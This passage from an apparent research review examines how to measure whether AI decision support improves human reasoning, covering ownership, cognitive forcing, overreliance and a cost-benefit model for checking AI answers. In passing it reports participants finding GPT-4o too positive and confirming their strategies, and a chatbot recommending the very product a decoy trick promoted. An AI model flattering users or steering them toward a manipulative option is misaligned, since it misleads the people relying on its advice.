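Elapsed time can be a poor guide to how far someone's thinking has progressed. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write about the four-day working week. One group could discuss the essay with an AI tutor from the start, but the AI would write text for them only once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. Another group got the writing feature after the same number of minutes as someone in the first group, whatever they had written. Of the 60 people in the second group who got it, 38 had not yet written both a position and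 an argument, including 16 with empty drafts. To judge whether advice came early or late, researchers should therefore look at what the person has written so far, or ask which option they are leaning towards and how firmly.

A coder can check whether the AI's input refers to the person's reasons by listing Maya's reasons and marking which of them each comment addresses. The note about the rent clause addresses her plan to stay two years. A general warning that landlords can be difficult addresses none of her reasons, even if it appears beside her sentence about the rent.

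Software can measure how much of the AI's wording ends up in the user's text, but this is a weak sign of integration because someone may copy a sentence after careful thought, or adopt an idea and put it in new words. In Su and colleagues' study, text copied word for word from the AI made up 47% of the average essay when the AI would write from the start, 27% when people had to develop an argument first, and 25% with the matched delay. Holding back the writing feature seems to have reduced copying whether or not people had formed a position, although the matched-delay group was recruited later rather than assigned at random. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) pairs similarity scores with a think-aloud study, in which a researcher coded each time someone adopted, edited or rejected part of a suggestion. This coding comes closer to measuring integration, but the study had only four participants.

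A changed plan is better evidence that the AI's input mattered, though it doesn't show that the person understood why. The input can also affect someone's reasoning without changing their choice, as in the think-aloud study of sepsis treatment by Sivaraman and colleagues, so an unchanged plan isn't evidence of failure.

### Ownership and control

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". *Vibe Interventions* (2026) lists three sources of it: control over the thing, close knowledge of it, and having put something of oneself into it. It also notes that people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling the text is their own. Someone could agree with one of Su and colleagues' items, "I would feel comfortable publishing this essay under my name", and still feel that the AI had written the essay.

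Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) measures it separately from ownership and notes that it doesn't reliably match who contributed what, so researchers can't infer it from logs.

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) found that people's sense of ownership can fall while their sense of control stays the same. The study gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food deliveries to a refugee camp. Some worked without AI, some had a chatbot, and others had a chatbot and a worksheet modelled on the methods of professional negotiators. For some of those with a worksheet, the AI filled it in beforehand, and for the rest it filled it in gradually as they talked to it. Afterwards, participants rated three statements about control, such as "I had control over how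 I prepared my negotiation answers", and three about ownership, such as "The final preparation reflected my own reasoning".

Average ratings of control were between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 in every group, but ownership was lower with AI than without it (g = −0.42), and lower with the worksheets than with the chatbot alone (g = −0.23). Measuring only control would have missed these differences. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because more than half of the people who entered the study did not finish or did not qualify, and completion rates differed between groups.

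Ready-made questionnaires are often poorly suited to studying decisions. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes a standard workplace ownership questionnaire that includes items on guarding one's resources and feeling at home at work. These items wouldn't help much in finding out whether Maya's choice of flat feels like hers. Some researchers avoid ratings and instead ask people to estimate the time between an action and its result, since these estimates may shift when people feel in control. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) cites doubts about whether such methods predict how people interact with real tools. For most studies of decision support, it is probably better to ask people to rate a few plain statements.

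### New, relevant and used

Suppose Maya writes down everything she is considering, then reads four points from an AI, then revises her notes:

| The AI's point | Missing from her first notes? | Relevant to her choice? | Used afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord of flat A can raise the rent after six months | Yes | Yes | Yes, she asks him to remove the clause |
| Flat B is forty minutes from her work | No | Yes | Yes |
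| The kitchen in flat A was blue until March | Yes | No | No |
| The bar under flat C closes at 2 a.m. | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the four points were missing from her notes. Two of those three were relevant, and she used only one. A tool that produces many unfamiliar facts can therefore score well on novelty while contributing little to the decision.

Each of these judgements can go wrong. Maya may have known about the bar without writing it down. She may call a point irrelevant when an expert would call it essential. She may also use a point without having thought about it, so it helps to ask for reasons. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) coded the written reasons people gave for accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions about their writing. Ten of the reasons for accepting a suggested data source were vague approval, and only two were that the source fitted the proposal. Twenty of the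 reasons for rejecting one were that it fell outside the topic. If the study had only counted accepted suggestions, the vague approvals would have counted as successes.

Researchers should also count new options and new considerations separately. A recommendation may introduce a new option, such as a flat Maya had never seen, while a comment on her reasoning may introduce a new consideration about a flat she already likes. If researchers ask about only one kind, the comparison between the two designs will depend on which one they chose.

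### Questionnaire items that measure two things at once

Ratings are easy to collect, but the statements people rate often combine integration or insight with something else. In *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people solved puzzles with the help of an AI's reasoning, shown either as text or as a diagram of the argument. Participants rated whether they "had to work hard to process the AI's logic and integrate it" into their judgement. Wang and colleagues used this item to measure workload, which is reasonable. But it can't measure integration, because someone who disagrees with the statement may have integrated the AI's logic easily or may not have tried. Participants also rated the statement that the AI's reasoning "helped me gain a deeper understanding and learn new perspectives". Someone who understood their own view better but learned no new perspectives has no good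 way to answer.

Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) use "integrate" in a different sense in *Reflecti-Mate*, which asked whether a chatbot's questions "helped me integrate head, heart, and gut". The item is about combining a person's own facts, feelings and intuitions, so a high score would not show that the AI's input had entered the person's reasoning.

Each of these items can be split. Instead of asking about hard work and integration together, a questionnaire could include:

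- "The AI's input addressed the reasons I had given." (integration)
- "I changed my reasoning because of the AI's input." (integration)
- "The AI raised something relevant that I had not considered." (new insight)
- "The AI's input was hard to understand." (effort)

Even well-written items measure only what people noticed. In the verbal puzzles in Wang and colleagues' study, people with diagrams followed the AI's wrong reasoning about 14 percentage points less often and corrected its errors about 13 points more often, yet they gave lower ratings for understanding and new perspectives. In the visual puzzles, the diagrams made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad but received higher ratings for helpfulness. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the wrong format for both tasks.

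### Rationales from before and after

Participants can write a rationale, explaining what they plan to do and why, both before and after they see the AI's input. Comparing the two can show which points are new and whether and how the plan changed, without relying on their memory.

In a study by Tarvirdians and colleagues, 128 people facing a big life decision, such as whether to move abroad, first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to one of two chatbots that asked questions without giving advice. One chatbot tracked which kinds of thought a person had neglected. It split what people wrote into main thoughts and supporting details, and scored the depth of each thought as one plus its number of supporting details. These counts would also be a useful outcome measure, because a new main thought suggests new insight, while a new detail under an old thought suggests that the person developed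 an idea they already had.

The researchers based their results on counts of words associated with analysis, emotion and intuition. With the simpler chatbot, people's language became more analytical whatever style they had started with. That would be worrying in a tool meant to support people's own way of thinking, but some of the changes are hard to interpret. People whose first text was unusually emotional used less emotional language later with either chatbot. Regression to the mean would produce this even without AI, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme the second time. The more elaborate chatbot also asked scripted questions, such as what the person's heart wanted, so emotional words in the answers may partly reflect the questions.

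Neither group continued writing alone, so researchers can't tell how many of the later thoughts came from the chatbot and how many would have come with more time. Everett and colleagues' trial of diagnostic support also lacked this comparison.

Writing a first rationale can also change how people treat the AI's input, just as giving a first answer does. Researchers can test whether writing the rationale changed participants' decisions by asking only a randomly chosen half of them for one.

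### Blind expert coding

Experts can judge a point's relevance more reliably than people new to a task. In the negotiation study, two experienced negotiators listed what a well-prepared person could draw from the case documents. Both then coded answers from 100 participants against 61 items, and agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.73). A language model applied the finished scheme to all participants' answers.

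On average, people with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more of the checklist than people without it, and the worksheets added another 2.36 points over the chatbot alone. But an overall score would have hidden that the worksheets did not noticeably help people identify risks in their proposed deal. Risks were the only scored topic that the worksheets did not explicitly include.

Coverage doesn't measure new insight, because nobody wrote an answer before using the AI and the checklist can't show which points a person would have thought of alone. People also had their AI transcripts and worksheets beside them while they answered, so some of the extra coverage may be copying, which would fit with the fall in ownership.

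On answers it had not seen, the coding model matched the experts' full set of marks in 46% of cases. That is accurate enough to compare averages over hundreds of people, but not to decide whether one person had an insight.

To compare designs, it is probably best to combine rationales with blind coding. Researchers would give experts the first rationale, a plain list of the AI's points and the revised rationale, without saying which design the participant used. The list needs to be plain because comments shown within the participant's text would reveal the design. The experts would then mark whether each point was new, relevant and used, as in Maya's table. This takes far more work than a questionnaire, so a study might do it for only a random sample of participants.

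### An investment study of recommendations and comments

Reicherts and colleagues compared how two designs fit into people's thinking. Their study is small but covers nearly every measure discussed here.

The 21 participants managed a pretend portfolio of exchange-traded funds, which are traded like shares and usually hold shares in many companies. They chose from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years and spread the money across regions and industries. Four out of five people recruited online could not answer basic questions about such funds, so the researchers mostly recruited through their organisations and personal contacts.

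Everyone made three rounds of decisions, set in 2024, 2026 and 2028, with $10,000 of new money each time and a news article about the economy. They worked alone in the first round. In the other two, they used one AI assistant each, in random order, so this was a within-subjects study. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o and gave advice only once per round:

- RecommendAI gave its advice at the press of a button. It recommended two to four funds and commented on the ones the person already owned.
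- ExtendAI required people to write down which funds they planned to trade and why. It returned their text with its comments added in bold.

In one example, a person planned to put $2,000 into a technology fund "because of the AI boom". ExtendAI added that the fund depended heavily on a few large companies and suggested balancing it with other sectors or regions.

#### Results

For the ratings, the percentages show how many people chose an answer above the middle of a five-point scale:

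| Measure | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the round | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds opened for more detail | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Trades made | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Workload (shortened NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Was helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Considered its suggestions | 81% | 90% |
| Interfered with the decision | 24% | 19% |
| Trusted it | 71% | 76% |
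| Felt well informed | 71% | 71% |
| Felt confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Would use something like it in real life | 86% | 76% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

Reicherts and colleagues also measured diversification, meaning how widely each portfolio spread its money. They counted the countries in it and calculated how far it was from an equal split across countries and across 11 industry sectors. The last column below gives a 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations on the assumption that each person's two scores were uncorrelated:

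| Change during the round | RecommendAI | ExtendAI | Advantage of ExtendAI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | +2.33 | +3.00 | 0.67 | −2.7 to 4.0 |
| Distance from an equal split across countries | −0.369 | −0.732 | 0.36 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| Distance from an equal split across sectors | −0.349 | −0.275 | −0.07 | −1.1 to 1.0 |

#### Whether ExtendAI led to better decisions

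Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes. They describe the study as exploratory and report no significance tests, which is reasonable with 21 people. But the data don't support their conclusion, because zero is well inside all three intervals and RecommendAI did slightly better on the measure of balance across sectors. If each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the number of countries would narrow to about −1.7 to 3.1, which still includes zero.

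The measures are rough. A single emerging-markets fund can add many countries to a portfolio, and an equal split across countries may not suit a cautious investor, since it would put as much money into a tiny stock market as into a huge one.

The study can't show that either assistant improved diversification compared with no AI, because everyone had an assistant in the last two rounds. People also had more money to invest each time, so they might have added more countries anyway.

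#### Time and workload

The difference in time is the clearest result and is far too large to be chance. People spent 8.4 minutes writing their rationale for ExtendAI, which accounts for nearly all of the extra 8.9 minutes. After the advice appeared, they started trading slightly sooner with ExtendAI (1.8 minutes) than with RecommendAI (2.1 minutes). Reicherts and colleagues suggest that ExtendAI shifts people's effort to before the advice, while RecommendAI shifts it to afterwards, when they have to evaluate the recommendations. The 20-second difference only weakly supports the claim about RecommendAI.

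The difference in workload is much less certain. Its interval runs from about −5 to 14 points under the same assumption, so the study doesn't show that ExtendAI felt more demanding, even though people took twice as long with it.

#### New insight

Only three more people reported new insights with RecommendAI than with the other assistant (14 against 11). Even if only three people had answered differently for the two assistants, all in favour of RecommendAI, a standard test on these counts would give p = 0.25.

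The instructions to the two assistants could also have caused a gap. The researchers told RecommendAI always to suggest at least two funds that the person did not own, and told ExtendAI to avoid recommending specific funds, to make the designs clearly different. A version of ExtendAI that could name funds might have done as well as RecommendAI. As with the bundled designs described earlier, the comparison can't separate the effect of commenting on someone's reasoning from the effect of withholding specific suggestions.

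Another explanation, from Reicherts and colleagues, is that ExtendAI's help was so subtle that people often failed to notice it. That is possible, since Wang and colleagues found that ratings and performance can diverge, but it assumes that ExtendAI improved decisions more. Without that assumption, the simplest explanation for the ratings is that ExtendAI's comments contained fewer new ideas.

#### Integration

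ExtendAI's comments appeared next to people's reasons after they had written a plan, which suggests good integration with their thinking. In the technology-fund example, though, the comment addressed the choice of fund but not whether the reason for it, a boom that everybody has heard of, was a good reason to buy.

Reicherts and colleagues calculated how much each assistant influenced people's decisions. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades matched something it had suggested. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades had not been in the person's written plan. These percentages count different things, so they don't show that RecommendAI had twice the influence. A person might have bought a recommended fund anyway, which would inflate the 45%. The 23% excludes planned purchases that people dropped after reading ExtendAI's comments, and includes any new funds they thought of on their own.

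ExtendAI's ratings were only slightly better. Two more people considered its suggestions, and one fewer felt that it interfered. The researchers also asked people to place each decision on a scale from "fully made by AI" to "fully made by myself", but they report no results for this scale, which could have been the best evidence on ownership.

#### Confidence and later satisfaction

After each decision, people saw how their portfolio had performed over the next two years. With RecommendAI, 18 people had been confident before seeing the result, but only nine were satisfied afterward. With ExtendAI, 14 had been confident and 14 were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues think that ExtendAI gave people a better understanding of the risks, and that people using RecommendAI may have relied on it too much or felt less ownership of the decision.

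The 14 confident people and the 14 satisfied people may not have been the same, so the equal totals don't show that each person's confidence matched their satisfaction. Satisfaction also depended on invented prices over two years, while both assistants gave advice for a ten-year horizon. A well-diversified portfolio can do badly over two years, so some people may have been dissatisfied with a good decision. Even a gap of five people in satisfaction can't reach statistical significance on these counts, because the smallest possible p-value is about 0.06.

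#### The 11 to 10 split

Because preferences were evenly split, Reicherts and colleagues suggest that users fall into two groups, those who welcome ready-made recommendations and those who want to stay involved. But 15 of the 21 participants preferred whichever assistant they had used first. That could be chance (p is about 0.08), but some preferences may have come from the order of use rather than from a lasting difference between people. Participants may have found a button shallow after writing a detailed rationale, or writing tedious after using a button.

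Researchers could test for two groups by letting people use both assistants several times and seeing whether their preferences stay the same. They could also check whether a trait measured beforehand, such as how much people enjoy thinking hard, predicts which assistant they prefer.

### What the interviews add

The interviews are better evidence of why people used or ignored the advice. Several people felt RecommendAI shut them out of the decision, and one admitted to following it without much thought. Another said ExtendAI offered "a bit more control and agency". But one participant said he had reflected more with RecommendAI, and another found it more work because he wanted to check every point.

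One participant using ExtendAI had planned to choose between two biotechnology-related funds. The assistant pointed out that the funds had different focuses, so he could buy both, and he said he hadn't thought of that. This single case shows that comments on a person's own plan can contain something new, but not how often they do.

Participants didn't always want to hear something new. One realised he had been "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another warned that such confirmation could lead to overconfidence. Some said GPT-4o tended to be too positive. A more critical model might produce more insight in the same design, so the 52% may not apply to current models.

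Some comments that participants dismissed may have been useful. Several participants were trying to profit from the latest news, so they found advice about long-term diversification too general and ignored it, even though the investor they were acting for had asked for that kind of diversification. These participants would rate the advice unhelpful on a questionnaire, whereas an expert might classify it as relevant but unused.

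#### Three tensions

From the interviews and ratings, Reicherts and colleagues identify three tensions in the design of decision support.

**Advice should be easy to act on, but people should stay engaged.** Some people liked getting specific recommendations for what to do next, while others felt these left them too little to think about. ExtendAI left more of the thinking to users, but some didn't know how to improve their plan. The instruction not to name funds made this tension stronger than necessary. An assistant could explain a weakness first and offer specific remedies only if the user asks.

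**Advice should be new, but consistent with the user's reasoning.** Participants valued RecommendAI for ideas outside their plans, but sometimes couldn't see where its suggestions came from. Some found ExtendAI's comments easier to check because they built on familiar reasons, but one participant wanted it to be "less stuck in my way of doing things". Advice can sometimes be both new and consistent, as with the note about Maya's rent clause.

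**Advice should come neither too early nor too late.** RecommendAI could supply an answer before people had thought for themselves. ExtendAI gave feedback after they had written a plan, and participants who were still undecided found it more helpful than did those with a finished plan. This may be because a finished plan has fewer gaps to point out, or because people become attached to what they have written. One participant said, "you just want to believe in your belief."

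Blind coding could help separate these two reasons. If experts found that comments on finished plans contained fewer new and relevant points, the plans probably had fewer gaps. If the comments were equally good but people used them less, attachment to the plan would be the better explanation. Researchers could also randomly assign people to receive comments after writing a rough sentence or a full rationale. Because both assistants responded only once, the study can't show whether people would do best with comments at several stages.

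In the interviews, participants also expressed mixed feelings about the writing. Some found it annoying or struggled to put a vague strategy into words. Others said it stopped them from investing on a whim, or let them describe plans that would be hard to express with buttons. Participants suggested giving reasons for one fund at a time, or setting up trial trades on the screen and adding a line of explanation to each. These changes would remove much of the typing but still require people to explain their choices.

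## When extra mental effort is worth it

In the investment study, people spent more than eight minutes per round writing a plan before getting advice. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on how much it improves the decision and how much a better decision is worth.

### Effort and accuracy in ordinary choices

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, argue that people know several strategies for choosing and pick one by weighing its accuracy against its effort. For example, a thorough way to choose a flat is to score each one on rent, commute, size and noise, multiply each score by how much that feature matters, and add up the results. A shortcut is to take the flat with the shortest commute.

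They measured a strategy's effort by splitting it into elementary steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers, adding or multiplying, and counting the steps. They measured accuracy by how far a strategy improves on picking at random:

relative accuracy = (value of the option picked − value of a random pick) / (value of the best option − value of a random pick)

The value of an option is its weighted total, so the thorough method always scores 1. They then ran ten strategies on thousands of random choices between two, five or eight options. Five of them did as follows:

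| Strategy | Average steps | Accuracy when features matter about equally | Accuracy when one feature matters far more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up weighted scores | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add up scores, ignoring the weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Take the option that is best on the most important feature | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Drop options that fail a cutoff, one feature at a time | 87 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
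| Compare options in pairs and keep whichever wins on more features | 148 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

A good shortcut achieved about 90% of the possible improvement in roughly half the steps or fewer, but the right shortcut depended on the choice. Time limits also changed the ranking of methods. With only 50 steps allowed and features of similar importance, the thorough method fell to 0.28 because it ran out of time before covering every option, while adding up unweighted scores still reached 0.72.

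People adapted similarly in an experiment where they chose among four gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit. Under the limit, they looked at about half as much information and focused more on the most important information. At first, their relative accuracy was 0.33 with the limit and 0.63 without it. In the second half, the limit no longer made them less accurate (0.63 against 0.61).

Payne and colleagues acknowledge that counting every step as equally tiring is a simplification. The accuracy score also requires known weights, which Maya doesn't have. But the account usefully predicts that if software makes one strategy much easier, people will use it more.

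### Decision aids that save effort

By 1992, studies of decision quality had not confirmed the traditional assumption that people with more processing power will analyse problems in more depth and decide better. *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (Todd and Benbasat, 1992) describes the reasoning behind this assumption about decision aids. If a computer does the arithmetic, people should be able to use the thorough method with little effort.

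*An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* (Todd and Benbasat, 1991) tested what people do with the effort they save. Todd's 1988 dissertation of the same name describes the three experiments, in which people thought aloud while choosing from a list of options. In the first two, some people had a decision aid and others did not. With 10 or 20 options, almost everyone with the aid eliminated options one feature at a time, a strategy the aid made easy. People without it mostly took a different shortcut. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much information they processed, so the aid had not led to deeper analysis.

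The aid may have been too weak to make thorough comparison attractive, so for the third experiment Todd made it better at adding up the differences between options and worse at eliminating options. There was some evidence that people would then use the more thorough strategy. Todd and Benbasat conclude that people tend to use an aid to reduce effort, and that studies should look at effort and quality together.

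Chu and Spires (2000) object that saving effort alone can't explain why people change strategies, because people also consider how good each strategy's decisions are. This seems right, since someone who cared only about effort would pick at random. Either way, designers are most likely to get people to use a better strategy by making it the easy one. When an AI recommends an answer, though, the easiest strategy is to accept it.

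### When checking the AI's answer pays

Suppose Maya has an answer from an AI and could check it herself. Checking has two possible effects on the decision. It may correct a wrong answer, or it may talk her out of a right one. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, checking is worth it when

(*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*) × *L* > *c*

where

- *e* is the chance that the AI is wrong
- *d* is the chance that checking corrects a wrong answer
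- *f* is the chance that checking makes her reject a right answer
- *L* is the cost of a mistake
- *c* is the cost of checking, including the time and the mental strain.

Say the AI tells Maya that the lease on flat A fixes the rent for two years. If it is wrong, she will pay an extra $100 a month for 18 months, or $1,800. Reading the lease takes her half an hour, which she values at $10. The AI is wrong 10% of the time, she would correct 60% of its mistakes, and she would wrongly overrule 2% of its right answers. Reading the lease therefore lowers her chance of a mistake by 4.2 percentage points (0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.02). That is worth about $76, far more than the $10 her time is worth.

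If she had asked where to buy moving boxes, and a mistake would cost only $40, the same half hour of checking would gain her $1.68. With these numbers, checking is worth the time once a mistake would cost more than about $240.

A better AI changes the result more than one might expect. The table shows the gain from checking after subtracting the $10:

| | A mistake costs $40 | A mistake costs $1,800 |
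|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 10% of the time | −$8 | +$66 |
| AI wrong 1% of the time | −$11 | −$35 |

If Maya checked the better AI's answers, she would introduce more mistakes than she removed, so higher stakes would make checking more harmful. Even if she never overruled a right answer, she would gain about $11 on the lease, barely more than the check costs. To improve on a very accurate AI, people have to be very good at telling which of its answers are wrong.

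Based on the formula, a design might also get people to check more by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking, or by making the answer easier to check.

### Forcing people to think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. There were six conditions:

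- **No AI:** People worked alone.
- **Explanation:** The AI's suggestions appeared immediately, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour.
- **Uncertainty:** This was the same, but the AI also showed its confidence when it was unsure.
- **On demand:** People had to click to see the suggestions.
- **Update:** People answered first, then saw the suggestions and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** The suggestions appeared after 30 seconds.

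The last three are forms of cognitive forcing. Each person used two designs, for 12 scored questions each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestions shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

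Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, though on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had not seen its mistakes. It did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI's suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if it appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. This loss offset most of the gain on questions the AI got wrong.

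The paper's summary overstates the evidence for another well-known finding, a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but trust and preference were not significantly lower, and difficulty ratings were almost identical (2.84 against 2.86). The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the AI less did better when it was wrong, but they may have liked it less because they had noticed its mistakes.

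Later evidence on the drawbacks of thinking first is more encouraging. In Yan's study, thinking first protected student teachers from flawed advice and did no measurable harm when the advice was sound.

### Making the answer easier to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because checking them took about as much work as doing the task alone. If so, explanations should help when a task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

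The study tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so people could spot the mistake by looking carefully.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference in small mazes, where finding the exit was easy anyway. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The result for medium mazes was in the expected direction but uncertain.

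The next studies more directly changed how hard it was to check the AI's answer. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") described the same path but were tedious to follow, and people who got them accepted the AI's mistakes about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people used this version, so the true rate may be above zero, but people evidently don't follow an AI when its mistake is obvious.

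When 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher. In a fifth study, people put a higher dollar value on explanations that were easier to check and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results support the cost-benefit account better than the idea that people are too lazy or too trusting to check. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a highlighted path is close to a proof. A highlight on an X-ray can't show as plainly that a diagnosis is wrong. The approach should work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, an AI could quote the rent clause and link to the page, which would cut Maya's half hour to a minute.

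*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, will extend the question to other tasks. About 600 people in China and the United States will solve easy and hard reasoning problems with right and wrong AI advice. The trial will measure accuracy and confidence but not effort, so it can show whether people are more easily misled on hard problems but not whether they try less.

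### Need for cognition

People also differ in how much they enjoy or dislike hard thinking. This personality trait is called need for cognition, and questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into a higher and a lower half on this trait. On questions where the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient removed and the best replacement chosen) rose with cognitive forcing from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. Only the first increase was significant, and the researchers warn that cognitive forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

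Their data barely support this worry, though it is reasonable. When they counted only whether people removed the right ingredient, the two halves gained almost equally (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%). Also, a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't show that the groups differ. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference between the nine-point and three-point gains could easily be due to chance. However, people in the higher half liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions, while the lower half rated both about the same.

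Vasconcelos and colleagues expected that people's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking, would change how much explanations helped them in the largest mazes, but did not find this. An unplanned analysis of the medium mazes suggested that explanations made less difference to people who enjoy thinking. That would make sense if these people check the AI's answer even without an explanation, but the finding needs a planned test.

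### Support that adapts to the person

If cognitive forcing helps only some people on some questions, an AI could use it selectively. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to train such a system. Researchers recorded 142 people using four kinds of AI assistance to choose exercise programmes for fictional patients. An algorithm learned from these records which kind to offer, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's traits, such as need for cognition.

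Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports two larger experiments on this approach, with 316 and 964 people. The system chose between options such as a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer. In both experiments, people were significantly more accurate with a version trained for accuracy than with a fixed design that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, they were also more accurate than either the AI or people working alone.

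The result is promising and was consistent across two sizeable samples. But the announcement gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the gain would justify the effort of building such a system. A comparison with a fixed rule, such as "withhold the answer when the AI is unsure", would also help show how much the personal adaptation adds.

### A chatbot that asks questions

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, compared AI that gives answers with AI that prompts reflection. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, using scenarios designed to trigger four well-known biases. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Some had paid $300 and others only $30, which should not affect their choice because neither sum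 was refundable.

One group had no AI, and another could consult a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The last group did too, but its chatbot was instructed to ask questions that encourage reflection, such as "What would a successful outcome look like?", and not to give answers.

The first four rows of the table show how much a detail that should not matter changed people's choices. Smaller numbers mean less bias.

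| | No AI | Optional chatbot | Required chatbot | Required reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the worse room after paying more (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Switched to a less reliable route after one unlucky trip (points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Shift in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a high random number | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Abandoned the cheap subscription when a pointless third option appeared (points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
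| Median time for the whole survey (minutes) | 6.0 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Finished the survey | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

The required chatbot reduced the first three biases significantly and made the fourth worse. In the subscription scenario, it sometimes identified the pointless option as a sales trick but then recommended the product that the trick promotes. The reflective chatbot had no significant effect on any of the four biases, although people spent just as long with it.

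Part of the reason may be that the questions did not suit the tasks. Someone who has no idea how many babies are born each day can't find out by reflecting. The reflective chatbot did make people more consistent in a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. This may not be an improvement, since there are respectable reasons to treat pulling a lever differently from pushing a man off a bridge.

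Dropout makes all these results less certain. More than a third of people in the reflective group left before the end, compared with 6% of those without AI, and the people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some effects could shrink greatly or reverse. Dropout is also an important result itself, because a design can't improve the decisions of people who refuse to use it.

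### A first attempt before asking the AI

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found a large benefit from a small amount of forced effort. They gave 130 people two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One group had no AI and got 33% right. Another could click on prepared questions to ChatGPT and got 49% right. A third group first saw each puzzle without ChatGPT and could skip it, then saw it again with ChatGPT. This group got 38% right on the first attempt and 67% on the second.

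The researchers think that trying first made people notice a conflict between their intuition and the AI's answer, and so think more analytically. But they did not measure effort or reasoning, and there is a simpler explanation. People who tried first may have done better mainly because they asked ChatGPT for the answer more often. They used about twice as many prompts (1.33 versus 0.63 over the two puzzles), and ChatGPT's answers were always correct. They also got a second look at each puzzle.

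The difference between the two groups with ChatGPT (p = 0.029) would no longer be statistically significant after a simple correction for the three comparisons. The study also provides no evidence about overreliance, because no participant saw a wrong answer.

In both this study and BIT's, much of the benefit probably came from receiving correct answers, and thinking harder may have contributed little. To test whether effort itself helps, a study needs to give people some wrong answers, as Buçinca and colleagues' did, and measure effort directly.

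### Plotting effort and quality together

The simplest way to compare designs is to plot decision quality against effort. A design is dominated if another gives decisions at least as good for no more effort, and is better on at least one of the two. In Payne and colleagues' simulation, when features mattered about equally, comparing options in pairs took 148 steps and reached an accuracy of 0.62, while adding up unweighted scores took 85 steps and reached 0.89. Comparing in pairs was therefore dominated in that situation.

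The designs that remain form a frontier, along which better decisions cost more effort. Moving from the single most important feature to unweighted scores buys 0.20 of accuracy for 25 extra steps. Moving on to weighted scores buys only 0.11 for another 75. Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on the stakes:

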